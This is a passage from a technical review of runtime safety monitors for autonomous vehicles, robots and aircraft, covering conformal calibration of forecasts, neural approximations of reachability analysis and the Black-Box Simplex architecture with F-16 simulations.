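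Simulation can supply the examples much faster, but then the guarantee applies to hazards as the simulator generates them. Another approach is to rely less on the monitor. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text on aircraft system safety, states that designers usually need two or more protective design principles, such as redundancy and backup systems. If the monitor missed 2% of hazards and a second, independent layer caught 99.5% of those, together they would meet the target. But independence is hard to show, since fog or a faulty sensor may cause both layers to fail at once.

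### Calibrating forecasts of temporal-logic requirements

Lindemann and colleagues calibrate the robustness score that their monitor computes from a forecast trajectory. Each new requirement needs a new calibration, although the forecasting network stays the same. Their calibration score is the amount by which the forecast was too optimistic:

$$R = \rho(\hat x) - \rho(x)$$

$\rho(\hat x)$ is the robustness score of the predicted trajectory, and $\rho(x)$ is the score of the real one. Conformal prediction gives a margin $C$ such that $R$ exceeds $C$ in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. The monitor passes a run only if $\rho(\hat x) > C$.

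Suppose the forecast for the two aircraft in formation scores 4, meaning they have 4 metres to spare. With $C = 3$, the monitor passes the run because the real score should be at least 1. With $C = 6$, it cannot rule out a breach.

Lindemann and colleagues call this the direct method. It gives a tight margin but does not show which part of a complicated requirement is at risk. Their indirect method first puts a margin around the predicted state at each future time, then computes the worst score that any trajectory within those margins could have. An engineer can then see when a violation would occur and which limit it involves.

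Setting a separate margin for each time step takes much more data. All the margins must hold at once, so the method divides the permitted failure rate among the time steps. With 200 steps and a total permitted rate of 5%, each step gets 0.025%, which requires 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

Lindemann and colleagues' F-16 study required a simulated aircraft to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds during a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. The network used only past altitudes, with 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. The direct method's margin held in 96 of the 100 test runs, against a target of 95%. Every run that either method passed met the altitude requirement. The indirect method gave more pessimistic scores.

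Their second study used two neural controllers that steer a simulated car through a long bend. The simulator runs in real time, so they had only 200 calibration runs and could apply only the direct method. On the requirement to stay near the lane centre, the monitor wrongly passed one run in 100 with one controller and none with the other.

#### Which error the 5% limits

The 5% in these studies is a share of all runs, while the flight-test monitor's miss rate is a share of unsafe runs. These can differ greatly when unsafe runs are rare. If one run in 100 breaks the requirement, a monitor with a 5% allowance could miss every unsafe run and still satisfy its bound. The allowance has to be well below the hazard's frequency to give a useful limit on the miss rate.

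The margin also holds only for a forecast made at one preset moment, such as 2.3 seconds into the F-16 runs. A monitor in service would forecast repeatedly. If it made ten forecasts in a run, each with a 5% chance of an error larger than the margin, the chance of at least one such error could be as high as 50%. Engineers can restore the 5% bound for a whole run by calibrating on the largest error in each run, but this makes the margin larger.

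### Allowing for a bounded shift

The usual objection to these guarantees is that conditions change. Tyres wear, new kinds of vehicle appear, and a simulator never matches the real machine exactly. After such a distribution shift, the new run is no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the ranking argument fails.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, extend the method of Lindemann and colleagues to cases where engineers can put a limit on the shift. One way to measure a shift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to the same event. If this distance is at most $\eta$, then

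$$P_{new}(R > C) \le P_{old}(R > C) + \eta$$

To keep the failure rate at $\varepsilon$ in the new conditions, engineers therefore calibrate for a rate of $\varepsilon - \eta$ in the old ones. The number of examples needed rises to

$$N + 1 \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon - \eta}$$

With a target failure rate of 5%, engineers need at least 19 runs if there is no shift and 99 if the shift is 4%. If the shift is as large as the target rate, no finite margin can guarantee that rate, however much data they have.

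That condition is strict, because small physical changes can produce large shifts by this measure. In one of the 2023 experiments, a simulated robot arm picks up a box and shows it to a human inspector. During calibration, the box starts at a random point in a square 20 centimetres wide. For the test, the team moved the square by one centimetre along each axis. The old and new squares overlap by about 90%, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of starting positions is nearly 0.1. The shift in the calibration scores was smaller, at an estimated 0.05 to 0.08, and the method reached its target of 80% coverage. A shift of that size would have ruled out any guarantee if the failure target had been 5%.

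A simulated drone swarm came even closer to the limit. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reduced the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9, a change of less than 2%. For a requirement that one drone avoid obstacles and reach its goal, the estimated shift was 0.172, which used up 86% of the permitted failure rate of 0.2. The enlarged margin still held at the promised rate. But few people would accept a collision monitor that could fail 20% of the time, and if the permitted rate were 1 in 10,000, the shift would have to be smaller than 1 in 10,000 too.

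Both teams estimated the shift by comparing calibration runs with runs from the new conditions. This was reasonable for checking the method, but a designer would need a limit on the shift before the machine met those conditions. The teams suggest treating this limit as a tuning parameter, as engineers do in other areas of control. This makes the margin more cautious, but the guarantee then depends on how well the designer guesses the limit.

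A monitor can also cause a shift by acting. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that computes the worst score within the enlarged margins and triggers a safety override when that score is negative. After an override, the machine may enter states that no calibration run contained. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar problem in systems that update their safety margins. New margins change how the system behaves, which changes the errors the margins were meant to cover. Recording calibration runs with the monitor switched on would help, but every change to the margin would require new recordings.

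### Adjusting the margin during operation

If nobody can limit the shift in advance, the monitor can watch for it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the margin after each forecast according to whether the last one was large enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the target failure rate, $\varepsilon_t$ the rate the monitor currently calibrates for, and $m_t$ equal to 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. The update is

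$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma(\varepsilon - m_t)$$

A failed forecast lowers $\varepsilon_t$ and widens the margin, while a successful one raises $\varepsilon_t$ slightly and narrows it. With a target of 10%, one failure offsets nine successes, so the adjustments balance when one forecast in ten fails.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. Once $\varepsilon_t$ falls below 0, the margin is infinite and the next forecast cannot fail. Once it rises above 1, the margin is empty and the next forecast must fail. So $\varepsilon_t$ can never move more than one step beyond the range from 0 to 1, and over $T$ forecasts

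$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \varepsilon\right| \le \frac{\max\{\varepsilon_1,\,1-\varepsilon_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if they aren't exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed margin failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive margin stayed close to its target.

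With a 10% target and the step size Gibbs and Candès chose, $\gamma = 0.005$, the right-hand side of the bound is $181/T$, so it guarantees a result within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 forecasts, or half an hour at ten a second. A larger step size adapts faster but makes the margin swing between too wide and too narrow. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one, because it covers only the average over the whole stream of data.

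### Tracking the errors of a world model

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to robots that work from camera images. The robots use a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change that state. A second network, the value function $V$, estimates how close the robot would come to failure if it took the safest actions from then on. When $V$ falls to a threshold, a learned safety policy takes over from the normal controller.

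The value function learns from imagined runs inside the world model, so it inherits the model's mistakes. Cao and Bansal's remedy is to compare each prediction with the next image. The distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the image is the prediction error, and adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius $q$. The robot then acts on the lowest value within that radius of its prediction $\hat z$:

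$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

When the model is accurate, the radius is small and the system behaves almost as it would without the correction. A large error increases the radius and makes the system more conservative. Cao and Bansal cap the radius using separate calibration runs, since states very far from the prediction may be physically impossible. At the start of a run, when there are no recent errors from which to set the radius, it is at its cap.

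The baselines were three existing systems. LatentSafe uses the value function as it is. UNISafe trains several prediction networks and treats a situation as unsafe when they disagree. ACoFi checks whether the value function is consistent with its own later estimates.

#### The slippery road

The first test uses a simulated car that steers around obstacles. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 1,500 runs, then added a slippery region where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. In the run they present, the cars using the existing systems hit an obstacle. UNISafe's networks all made the same error, so the disagreement among them stayed low. ACoFi's check compared the value function with estimates from the same faulty model, so it did not detect the problem. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery region, and the new system steered away in time.

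This example shows well why a learned monitor should compare its predictions with measurements. Agreement within a model, or among similar models, is weak evidence that the predictions are right. The example is a very limited test of driving safety, because the car is a simple simulation and the example was chosen to show the effect.

#### Robot arms in simulation and on hardware

In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the new system had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. Cao and Bansal then deliberately made the world model inaccurate by changing its time step or feeding it old images. The new system kept the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures, largely because it classified many states as unfamiliar and stalled, unable to get back to the task. The new system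 also left more tasks unfinished than under normal conditions. Leaving a task unfinished is much better than breaking a vase, but stalling is not always safe for a vehicle in traffic.

The hardware test used a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, some of which had originally succeeded and some failed, and each system could intervene. Each of the four systems ran on 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

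| Condition | Result on recordings that had failed |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | All four systems rescued a significant number |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the pan | The new system and UNISafe rescued many, the other two few |
| Images 10 steps old | The best existing system rescued half as many as the new one |

At 15 steps a second, images 10 steps old are two thirds of a second out of date. The rescues are real physical interventions, which provide stronger evidence than a monitor that runs without intervening. But the recorded movements could not respond to what happened, and the task is very different from driving or flying.

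The new system averaged 39.6 milliseconds per step on a high-end graphics card, about twice as long as the others, because it has to search for the lowest value. This average fits within the arm's 67-millisecond control cycle, but Cao and Bansal give no worst-case time.

The paper states that the method reacts to errors and provides no formal safety guarantee. Its theorem limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, and the limit is loose. With the simulation's settings, the error can exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and one run in 20 may exceed that share. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the system's own interventions can make them differ. Even when the latent state is correct, the value may be wrong because the value function learned from the faulty model.

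### Coverage at the critical moment

If a monitor makes 36,000 forecasts in an hour and 1% may fail, a long-run average allows all 360 failures to happen in a row. In the Uber crash, 5.6 seconds passed between detection and impact. A monitor that failed only during those seconds, but on every forecast, would still have been right 99.8% of the time in that hour.

Failures are likely to cluster in dangerous situations, because situations that are hard to predict are often dangerous. Adaptive calibration can make this clustering worse. During an hour of easy motorway driving, prediction errors are small, so the margin shrinks until errors exceed it at the target rate. The margin is then still fitted to easy driving when the car meets its first difficult situation.

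The margin recovers only after failures. With a 10% target and $\gamma = 0.005$, each failure lowers $\varepsilon_t$ by 0.0045. In the worst case, $\varepsilon_t$ falls from 0.1 to below zero, where the margin becomes infinite, only after 23 consecutive failures. At ten forecasts a second, that takes 2.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 69 metres, more than its braking distance on a dry road. Cao and Bansal use a step size ten times larger and a 20% target, so five failures are enough, but their cap then limits how far the radius can grow.

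The monitor also cannot check a forecast until the predicted moment arrives. For a forecast 3 seconds ahead, a crash may already have happened by then. Cao and Bansal avoid most of this delay by checking predictions only one step ahead, but one-step errors are an imperfect guide to errors in long forecasts because errors grow quickly with the horizon.

Some prediction errors appear only when the safety response begins. A car cruising on a wet road may predict its own motion accurately because cruising uses little grip. If its forecast assumes dry-road braking, the error appears only when the car brakes, and by then it has waited too long. A separate estimate of road grip, or an occasional gentle test of the brakes, would give more protection than a record of past prediction errors.

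Engineers can also calibrate separately for each kind of dangerous situation, such as a pedestrian near the kerb at night, so that good results on empty roads do not hide bad ones there. Each category then needs its own unsafe examples. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% in each of 50 categories would take about 50,000 unsafe examples in total, and the guarantee would still not cover a hazard that fits none of the categories.

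## Can a neural network replace reachability analysis during operation?

Calibration covers only the kinds of run that engineers have recorded. Reachability analysis instead uses a model, without recordings, to compute every state a machine could enter within a given time. If none of those states is unsafe, no behavior the model allows can break a safety limit in that time. This computation is usually too slow for a monitor, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the result in about a millisecond.

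### What reachability analysis computes

The analysis works with sets of possible values instead of single measurements. Let $X_0$ be the set of states the machine may be in now, $U$ the commands it may receive and $D$ the disturbances that may act on it. If $\psi(x_0,u,d,t)$ is the resulting state after $t$ seconds, the reachable set over a horizon $T$ is

$$R_{[0,T]} = \{\psi(x_0,u,d,t) : x_0 \in X_0,\ u \in U,\ d \in D,\ 0 \le t \le T\}$$

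Suppose a small car is between 0 and 0.1 metres along a track and moving at 1.0 to 1.2 metres per second. After one second it is between 1.0 and 1.3 metres along, and this range is its reachable set. The set includes an obstacle at 1.25 metres, but a single simulation from the middle of both starting ranges ends at 1.15 metres and misses it.

For most machines, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, so the software encloses it in simpler shapes such as boxes. The extra states inside these shapes can cause false alarms but not missed ones. Hybrid systems, which switch between modes with different equations of motion, are harder to analyze. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it can reach an unsafe state, even within a time limit.

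During development, engineers typically analyse a large region of starting states over a long or unlimited time horizon, and the computation can take as long as it needs. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Predictive Monitoring* that a runtime monitor has a smaller problem, because it analyses only the current state over a short horizon. But it must repeat the analysis many times on limited hardware, and meet a deadline each time.

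### Real-time reachability on small cars

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, met such a deadline almost every time without a learned monitor. They tested a Simplex design on one-tenth-scale racing cars, in simulation and on hardware. The primary controller was a program that follows a planned path, a program that steers for the widest gap, or a neural network that steers from camera images. The monitor used a simple physics model with three constants fitted to driving data.

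Twenty times a second, the monitor takes the requested command, assumes the car will hold it for one second, and computes boxes that contain every position the car could reach. It assumes other cars keep their current speed and direction. If the boxes touch a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes, a safety controller takes over. The primary controller gets control back only after its commands have passed the test for 1.5 seconds.

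The monitor has 25 milliseconds for each check. It first computes a rough answer in ten time steps, then repeats the work with steps half as long, which tightens the boxes but takes about twice the time. It keeps halving the steps until it estimates that another repetition would exceed the limit. Stopping early leaves the boxes larger than necessary but still valid, so it can only add false alarms.

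On the car's own computer, a check took about 10 milliseconds on average and overran the 25-millisecond limit in at most 0.03% of cases. On the laptop that ran the simulations, the average was about 15 milliseconds, and nearly 3% of checks overran, or one every two seconds. The car's small computer did better partly because the real track was so narrow that the monitor often found a possible collision early, which ended that round of computation.

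The table converts the published collision rates in simulation into numbers of runs. Each controller drove 60 one-minute runs without the monitor and 60 with it.

| Primary controller | Collisions without monitor | Collisions with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 | 0 |
| Camera network | 41 | 12 |
| Gap follower | 6 | 10 |

The monitor helped the first two controllers a great deal. The gap follower's ten collisions all came at the lowest speed with the fewest cars, where it had not collided without the monitor. The weak point is probably the safety controller that takes over, which was a slower, unverified version of the same gap follower. The monitor also checks only whether the requested command leads to a collision, not whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, as the backup-trajectory test does. Musau and colleagues eliminated the collisions in later runs by making the horizon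 much longer, but the safety controller then drove far more of the time.

Uncertainty also reduces the time the camera network spends in control. The network was in control 80% of the time when the monitor treated the constants in its model as exact, but only 45% when it allowed for errors of 30% in them. If the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the share was 42% at 30% uncertainty and below 2% at 45% uncertainty. The boxes grow faster over longer horizons, and a horizon of one second was enough here only because the cars moved at 1.5 metres per second or less. A full-size car that needs 4.3 seconds to stop would need a horizon more than four times as long.

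### Training a network on the answers

In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) moved the slow computation into development. They used sampled trajectories to train a network for one particular system. The network then replaced the model checker, a program that determines whether a model can violate a requirement. It was right for 99.82% to 100% of states on three standard test problems. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* develops the method in four steps.

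1. Engineers sample states of the model. If dangerous states are rare, they also run the model backwards from unsafe states to find states that lead to them.
2. They label each sample according to whether the system can reach an unsafe state within time $T$. If the model has only one possible future from each state, a simulation settles this. Otherwise, a solver called dReal tries to prove that the system cannot reach an unsafe state, and if that fails, tries to prove that it can.
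3. They train a network on the labelled states. With 20,000 samples and three hidden layers of ten neurons each, this took between 2 and 19 seconds.
4. In operation, the monitor gives the network the current state and gets an answer in about a millisecond, however long the original analysis took.

A warning means that danger is possible within $T$ seconds. It doesn't guarantee that the backup controller can still prevent it, so the designer has to choose a $T$ longer than the whole response takes.

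The 2018 tests covered six simulated models, including a quadcopter, a cruise controller and a helicopter with 29 variables. The best network for each model classified 99.25% to 99.98% of test states correctly and wrongly classified up to 0.33% as safe. The harder models needed far more training data. For the helicopter, increasing the training set from 20,000 samples to a million reduced the share of states wrongly classified as safe from 0.84% to 0.04%. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training state was right only 67% of the time on the helicopter, so the networks had done more than memorize examples.

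Reachability analysis with a sound enclosure never misses a dangerous state, and the loss of this guarantee is the main drawback of using a network instead. The published rates for this error are percentages of all test states, including the safe ones. If one test state in 20 were dangerous, a rate of 0.33% would mean that the network missed 6.6% of the dangerous states.

Most of the errors lie close to the boundary between safe and dangerous states, which makes some of them less harmful. A machine drifting towards danger may cross the boundary undetected and trigger the alarm a moment later, with slightly less than $T$ seconds of lead time. Training for a somewhat longer $T$ would compensate for this delay, but it would not help with an error deep inside the dangerous region.

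Engineers can reduce the dangerous errors by lowering the score at which the network issues a warning, but this causes more false alarms. They can also search for states where the network and the labelling program disagree, and retrain the network on the dangerous ones it missed. On three models, including the quadcopter and the helicopter, five to ten rounds of retraining removed all such errors from the test set. On a model of a car's powertrain, 150 rounds only reduced them from 0.33% to 0.15%, and the search was still finding about 70 per round. According to the paper's proof, the process eventually removes every dangerous error, but only if the search always finds one when one exists, which is hard to guarantee.

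### Rejecting uncertain answers

Bortolussi and colleagues instead detect which of the network's answers are likely to be wrong. Their monitor uses conformal prediction to compare the network's output with its outputs on calibration examples, and computes two numbers. *Credibility* is high when the network's answer fits its output about as well as correct answers usually do. *Confidence* is high when the opposite answer would fit unusually badly.

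Suppose the network gives a 90% likelihood that a state is dangerous. The answer "dangerous" then has an error score of 0.1, and "safe" has a score of 0.9. If 4% of the calibration examples scored above 0.1, the credibility is about 0.04. If 0.5% scored above 0.9, the confidence is one minus that share, or about 0.995. A second, much simpler classifier learns from past errors how high credibility and confidence need to be, and the monitor rejects any answer that falls short on either. The check takes 0.3 to 2 milliseconds, depending mostly on the number of calibration examples.

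Engineers can also use the monitor to find where the network needs more data. In *active learning*, they draw a large pool of new states, label only those for which the monitor rejects the network's answer, and retrain the network on them. Bortolussi and colleagues compared this with adding the same number of random states. The table adds up their results, averaged over five repetitions, for five simulated models with 10,000 test states each.

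| Training data | Wrong answers in 50,000 | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted although the state was dangerous | Share of answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 208.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 6.2% |
| With random states added | 160.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 5.3% |
| With active learning | 49.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2% |

Active learning removed three quarters of the errors and four fifths of the rejections, but it did not reduce the errors that matter most for safety, which are dangerous states classified as safe without being detected as errors. There were seven of these across the five repetitions after active learning, compared with one before, and they made up all the undetected errors that remained. These counts are too small to show that active learning made things worse, but they do show that a lower total error rate does not guarantee fewer missed dangers. Designers can set a stricter rule for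 this kind of error.

A drawback of rejecting answers is that more than nine in ten of those rejected were correct. Active learning is also slow for models with several possible futures. One round took about two and a quarter hours, mostly to compute labels, though all of this happens before operation.

#### What to do with a rejected answer

A rejected answer means only that the network may be wrong, so the system has the same options as when a forecast is late. If it starts the backup manoeuvre every time, a rejection rate of 1.2% at ten checks a second would mean about 440 interventions an hour. A real machine might have fewer, because these tests sampled states from across the model's range, while a car or aircraft spends most of its time far from any limit. But the rejections would then occur mostly in situations where the monitor's decision matters.

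While the last accepted answer still covers the time budget, the system could instead rely on it and run a full reachability computation on another processor. This is safe only if the earlier answer was correct. If the computation does not finish in time, the backup controller has to take over.

### Noisy and incomplete measurements

The monitors described so far receive the machine's exact state, which no real monitor has. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* compares two designs that use recent noisy measurements instead. An end-to-end network maps the measurements directly to the answer. A two-step design uses one network to reconstruct the states and a second to classify them.

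In the helicopter test, the monitor received only one of 28 variables, the altitude. The two-step design was still right 99.84% of the time, and its rejection rule rejected 4% of the answers, including all 16 errors. Across the six simulated models, the two-step design rejected about 9% of answers on average, compared with 11% for the end-to-end network.

Those results come from independent samples, whereas a monitor in operation receives successive readings from the same run. When the team trained and tested the monitors on such sequences, the results were mostly worse. For an inverted pendulum, the two-step design's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 91.5%, and its rejections rose from 10% to 31%. On these sequences, the end-to-end network was more accurate than the two-step design for four of the six models, so the two-step design's advantage may not carry over to a moving vehicle.

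The team also tested the monitors with noisier sensors than those in the training data. Accuracy fell and rejections rose, so a sudden increase in rejections could be a warning that conditions have changed. However, the rejection rule caught a smaller share of the errors.

### Futures that branch

A car approaching a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on. If only the right turn is illegal, a monitor that predicts a single range of robustness scores for all three futures produces a wide one that includes both safe and unsafe values. GenQPM, the method introduced in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025), predicts a separate range for each kind of future.

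GenQPM uses a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic examples by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The model generates many possible trajectories from the current state. A classifier sorts them by manoeuvre, and the monitor computes the range of robustness scores for each manoeuvre. Calibration then adjusts each range so that it should contain the true score 90% of the time for that manoeuvre. Engineers can change the safety requirement without retraining the diffusion model, but they must recalibrate.

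Cairoli and colleagues tested GenQPM on synthetic data and compared the combined width of its ranges with that of a single range.

| Test | Single range | GenQPM |
|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 | 10.80 |
| Junction: no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 |
| Junction: distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 |
| Junction: both rules, and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 |
| Robot among obstacles | 1.09 | Infinite |

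Separate ranges help when the manoeuvres have clearly different outcomes. In the no-right-turn test, GenQPM always identified the right turn as the unsafe choice, so a monitor could block that turn and allow the other manoeuvres. When all the manoeuvres were safe, as in the test with the other car, using separate ranges only made the result wider.

The infinite width in the last test is a more serious problem. The robot rarely took two of its four routes, so the monitor had too few examples of them to set a finite range. Rare manoeuvres, such as a sudden swerve, are often the ones a safety monitor most needs to predict. Coverage also fell slightly below the 90% target for some manoeuvres, to as low as 86.2%.

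GenQPM needs a separate generative model for each road user who enters the scene, and it must be recalibrated as the scene changes. Cairoli and colleagues describe the generation time as very low but give no figure, so it is unclear whether the method could run in real time at a busy junction.

### Learned Markov models

A landing aircraft may have only noisy camera estimates of the positions of vehicles near the runway. Its monitor needs the probability of a collision to decide whether to abort the landing. A hidden Markov model suits this problem. It consists of states the monitor cannot observe directly, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each measurement in each state.

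Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn these probabilities from simulated runs, but store each one as a range. If a vehicle's chance of entering the runway in the next step is between 5% and 30%, the monitor uses the value in that range that gives the highest risk. As long as the ranges contain the true probabilities, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor that has the same measurements and knows the exact model.

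The ranges of possible risk narrow as data accumulate, but slowly for rare situations. The learning program therefore looks for sequences of measurements with wide ranges and runs more simulations of similar situations. In one test, this produced an equally good monitor with about two thirds as much exploration.

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on simulated landings, on one robot tracking another, and on a board game. In one of the robot tests, a Markov model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the measurement sequences, usually by a small amount. The model with probability ranges almost never underestimated it. This model also matched the ideal monitor much more closely than two methods that learned risk directly from measurements, although one of those was designed for systems without random behaviour.

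Cautious estimates take more computing time. On a robot model with 2,161 states, one cautious risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for a method using single probabilities, 1.6 for a neural method and 0.003 for simple regression. The team had not tried to make the cautious method fast. Model size is a bigger obstacle. On a landing model with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and the computation for a version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours.

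Engineers still have to choose the model's states and decide which transitions between them are possible. The guarantee disappears if they leave out a variable that matters. With some variables removed from the board game, the cautious monitor underestimated the risk for a significant number of sequences.

### What the network inherits from its model

A network trained on labels from a model can at best reproduce the model's answers. An accuracy of 99.9% means it agrees with the model on 999 states in 1,000. The accuracy figures for neural state classification and its successors all come from simulated systems, so they don't measure how well the model describes a real machine.

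Suppose engineers label states with a model that assumes dry-road braking. A car moving at 30 metres per second, 70 metres from an obstacle, gets the label "safe", although it needs 90 metres to stop on a wet road. A neural network that copied the model perfectly would repeat the error. The rejection rule would not catch it, because the rule's calibration labels come from the same model and the car's position and speed look ordinary.

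Engineers could give the network the road's grip as another input. The 2018 team tried something similar with a model of a nerve cell, varying its constants by up to 50% in either direction. The network wrongly classified 0.2% of states as safe when one or two constants varied, and between 1.3% and 1.6% when three to five varied.

They could instead label a state as dangerous if any plausible level of grip would lead to a crash. The network would then learn the same caution that, more than half the time, kept the camera network from driving the small cars. Training on recorded runs of the real machine would avoid the model, but each recording shows only one possible future, and few recordings end in danger.

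Real-time reachability also depends on its model, but engineers can widen its assumed ranges at any time without retraining. Its computation cannot miss a danger that the model includes. It is the better choice whenever it finishes in time, as it did for a four-variable car over one second. For a 28-variable helicopter or a much longer horizon, a network may be the only option fast enough, and the rest of the system must then tolerate a missed danger.

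## How can the response be verifiably safe when the forecast is learned?

A proof that a car can stop within 64 metres protects a pedestrian only if the learned predictor predicts the crossing while the car is at least 64 metres away. If it does not do so until the car is 50 metres away, the car can brake as proved and still hit the pedestrian.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The safety argument for a monitor with a backup controller rests on three claims:

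- **Safe response:** the backup controller works from every state in the safe set that engineers have computed for it.
- **Timely trigger:** the backup controller takes over while the machine is still in that set.
- **Correct state estimate:** the machine's true state matches the monitor's estimate to within a known error.

A learned forecast mostly affects the trigger, while learned perception affects the state estimate. Proving that the response is safe gives no evidence that the trigger or the state estimate is correct.

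*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) shows by experiment how a response proved safe can come too late. A wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Finding the safe set of each backup controller took about 100 minutes of computing time. In operation, the monitor predicted where the requested command would take the robot and switched to a backup controller if that state was outside the safe set.

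In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit. The largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres. On the real robot, with injected faults, the same one-step trigger allowed deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 metres. A 10-step forecast kept the robot within the limit in most tests, but only a 15-step forecast did so in all of them.

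The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so the backup controller took over too late on the real robot. (Guardrails slightly overshot its g-limit for a similar reason.) The longer forecast fixed this, but the team found the right length by experiment, so no proof covers the real robot.

Jäger and colleagues also used the monitor to supervise a neural controller that imitates a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. In the earlier fault tests, the monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, well within the 50-millisecond control cycle.

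### Black-Box Simplex

In the basic Simplex architecture, engineers verify the backup controller before operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks each of the backup controller's plans during operation, so neither the backup nor the main controller has to be verified beforehand. Each cycle has five steps.

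1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller, which may be a neural network, builds a plan that starts with this command and then tries to reach safety.
3. A trusted decision module checks whether the plan is *permanently safe*. The machine must stay within its limits throughout the plan, and also if it repeats the last command forever.
4. If the plan passes, the decision module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old plan.
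5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the decision module removes that command from the plan unless it is the only one left.

The requirement to stay safe forever plays the same role as the end condition of the backup-trajectory test.

If the stored plan is permanently safe, the rest of it is still permanently safe after the machine carries out the first command. A new plan can replace it only if it passes the same check for permanent safety. So a machine that starts with a permanently safe plan always has one, whatever the two controllers propose. If a check takes too long, the machine continues with the stored plan.

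A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which gives conditions for the primary controller to keep full control. Each of its commands must leave some way to reach safety, the backup controller must always find such a way, and the decision module must accept every plan that is permanently safe.

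The safety proof requires the plan to work for every disturbance in a given set $W$. In traffic, $W$ has to include what other drivers may do, and few plans will pass if it contains every possible swerve. Using a learned forecast to narrow $W$ to likely behaviour lets more plans pass, but the proof then no longer covers a driver who does something else. A calibrated forecast could limit how often, on average, drivers act outside $W$, but could not rule it out.

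#### The F-16 simulations

Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s spaced evenly around a large circle and flying towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The primary controller steered each aircraft straight across, on a course to collide in the middle.

The backup controller used neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original lookup table was hundreds of gigabytes. The networks give turn advice for avoiding one other aircraft at a time, so the team ran them for every pair of aircraft. The networks also assume that an aircraft starts turning at once, but an F-16 has to roll first. Nobody had verified that they would prevent collisions under these conditions.

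The decision module required the aircraft to stay 1,500 feet apart, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision. Each plan also had to end with the aircraft flying nearly level and every pair moving apart for several seconds. If the aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, the plan is permanently safe, because the squared distance between any two of them is a quadratic function of time that curves upwards and never shrinks once it starts growing.

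| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft stay much closer to their direct routes. In a test with seven aircraft, it still avoided collisions when the required separation was changed to 1,000 and 500 feet without retraining.

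These results show that two unreliable controllers can form a safe system, but the conditions were favourable. Each row is a single encounter. The decision module predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them, which is why a margin of half a foot was enough. It also controlled all the aircraft, so it never had to forecast what another pilot would do.

#### Computing time

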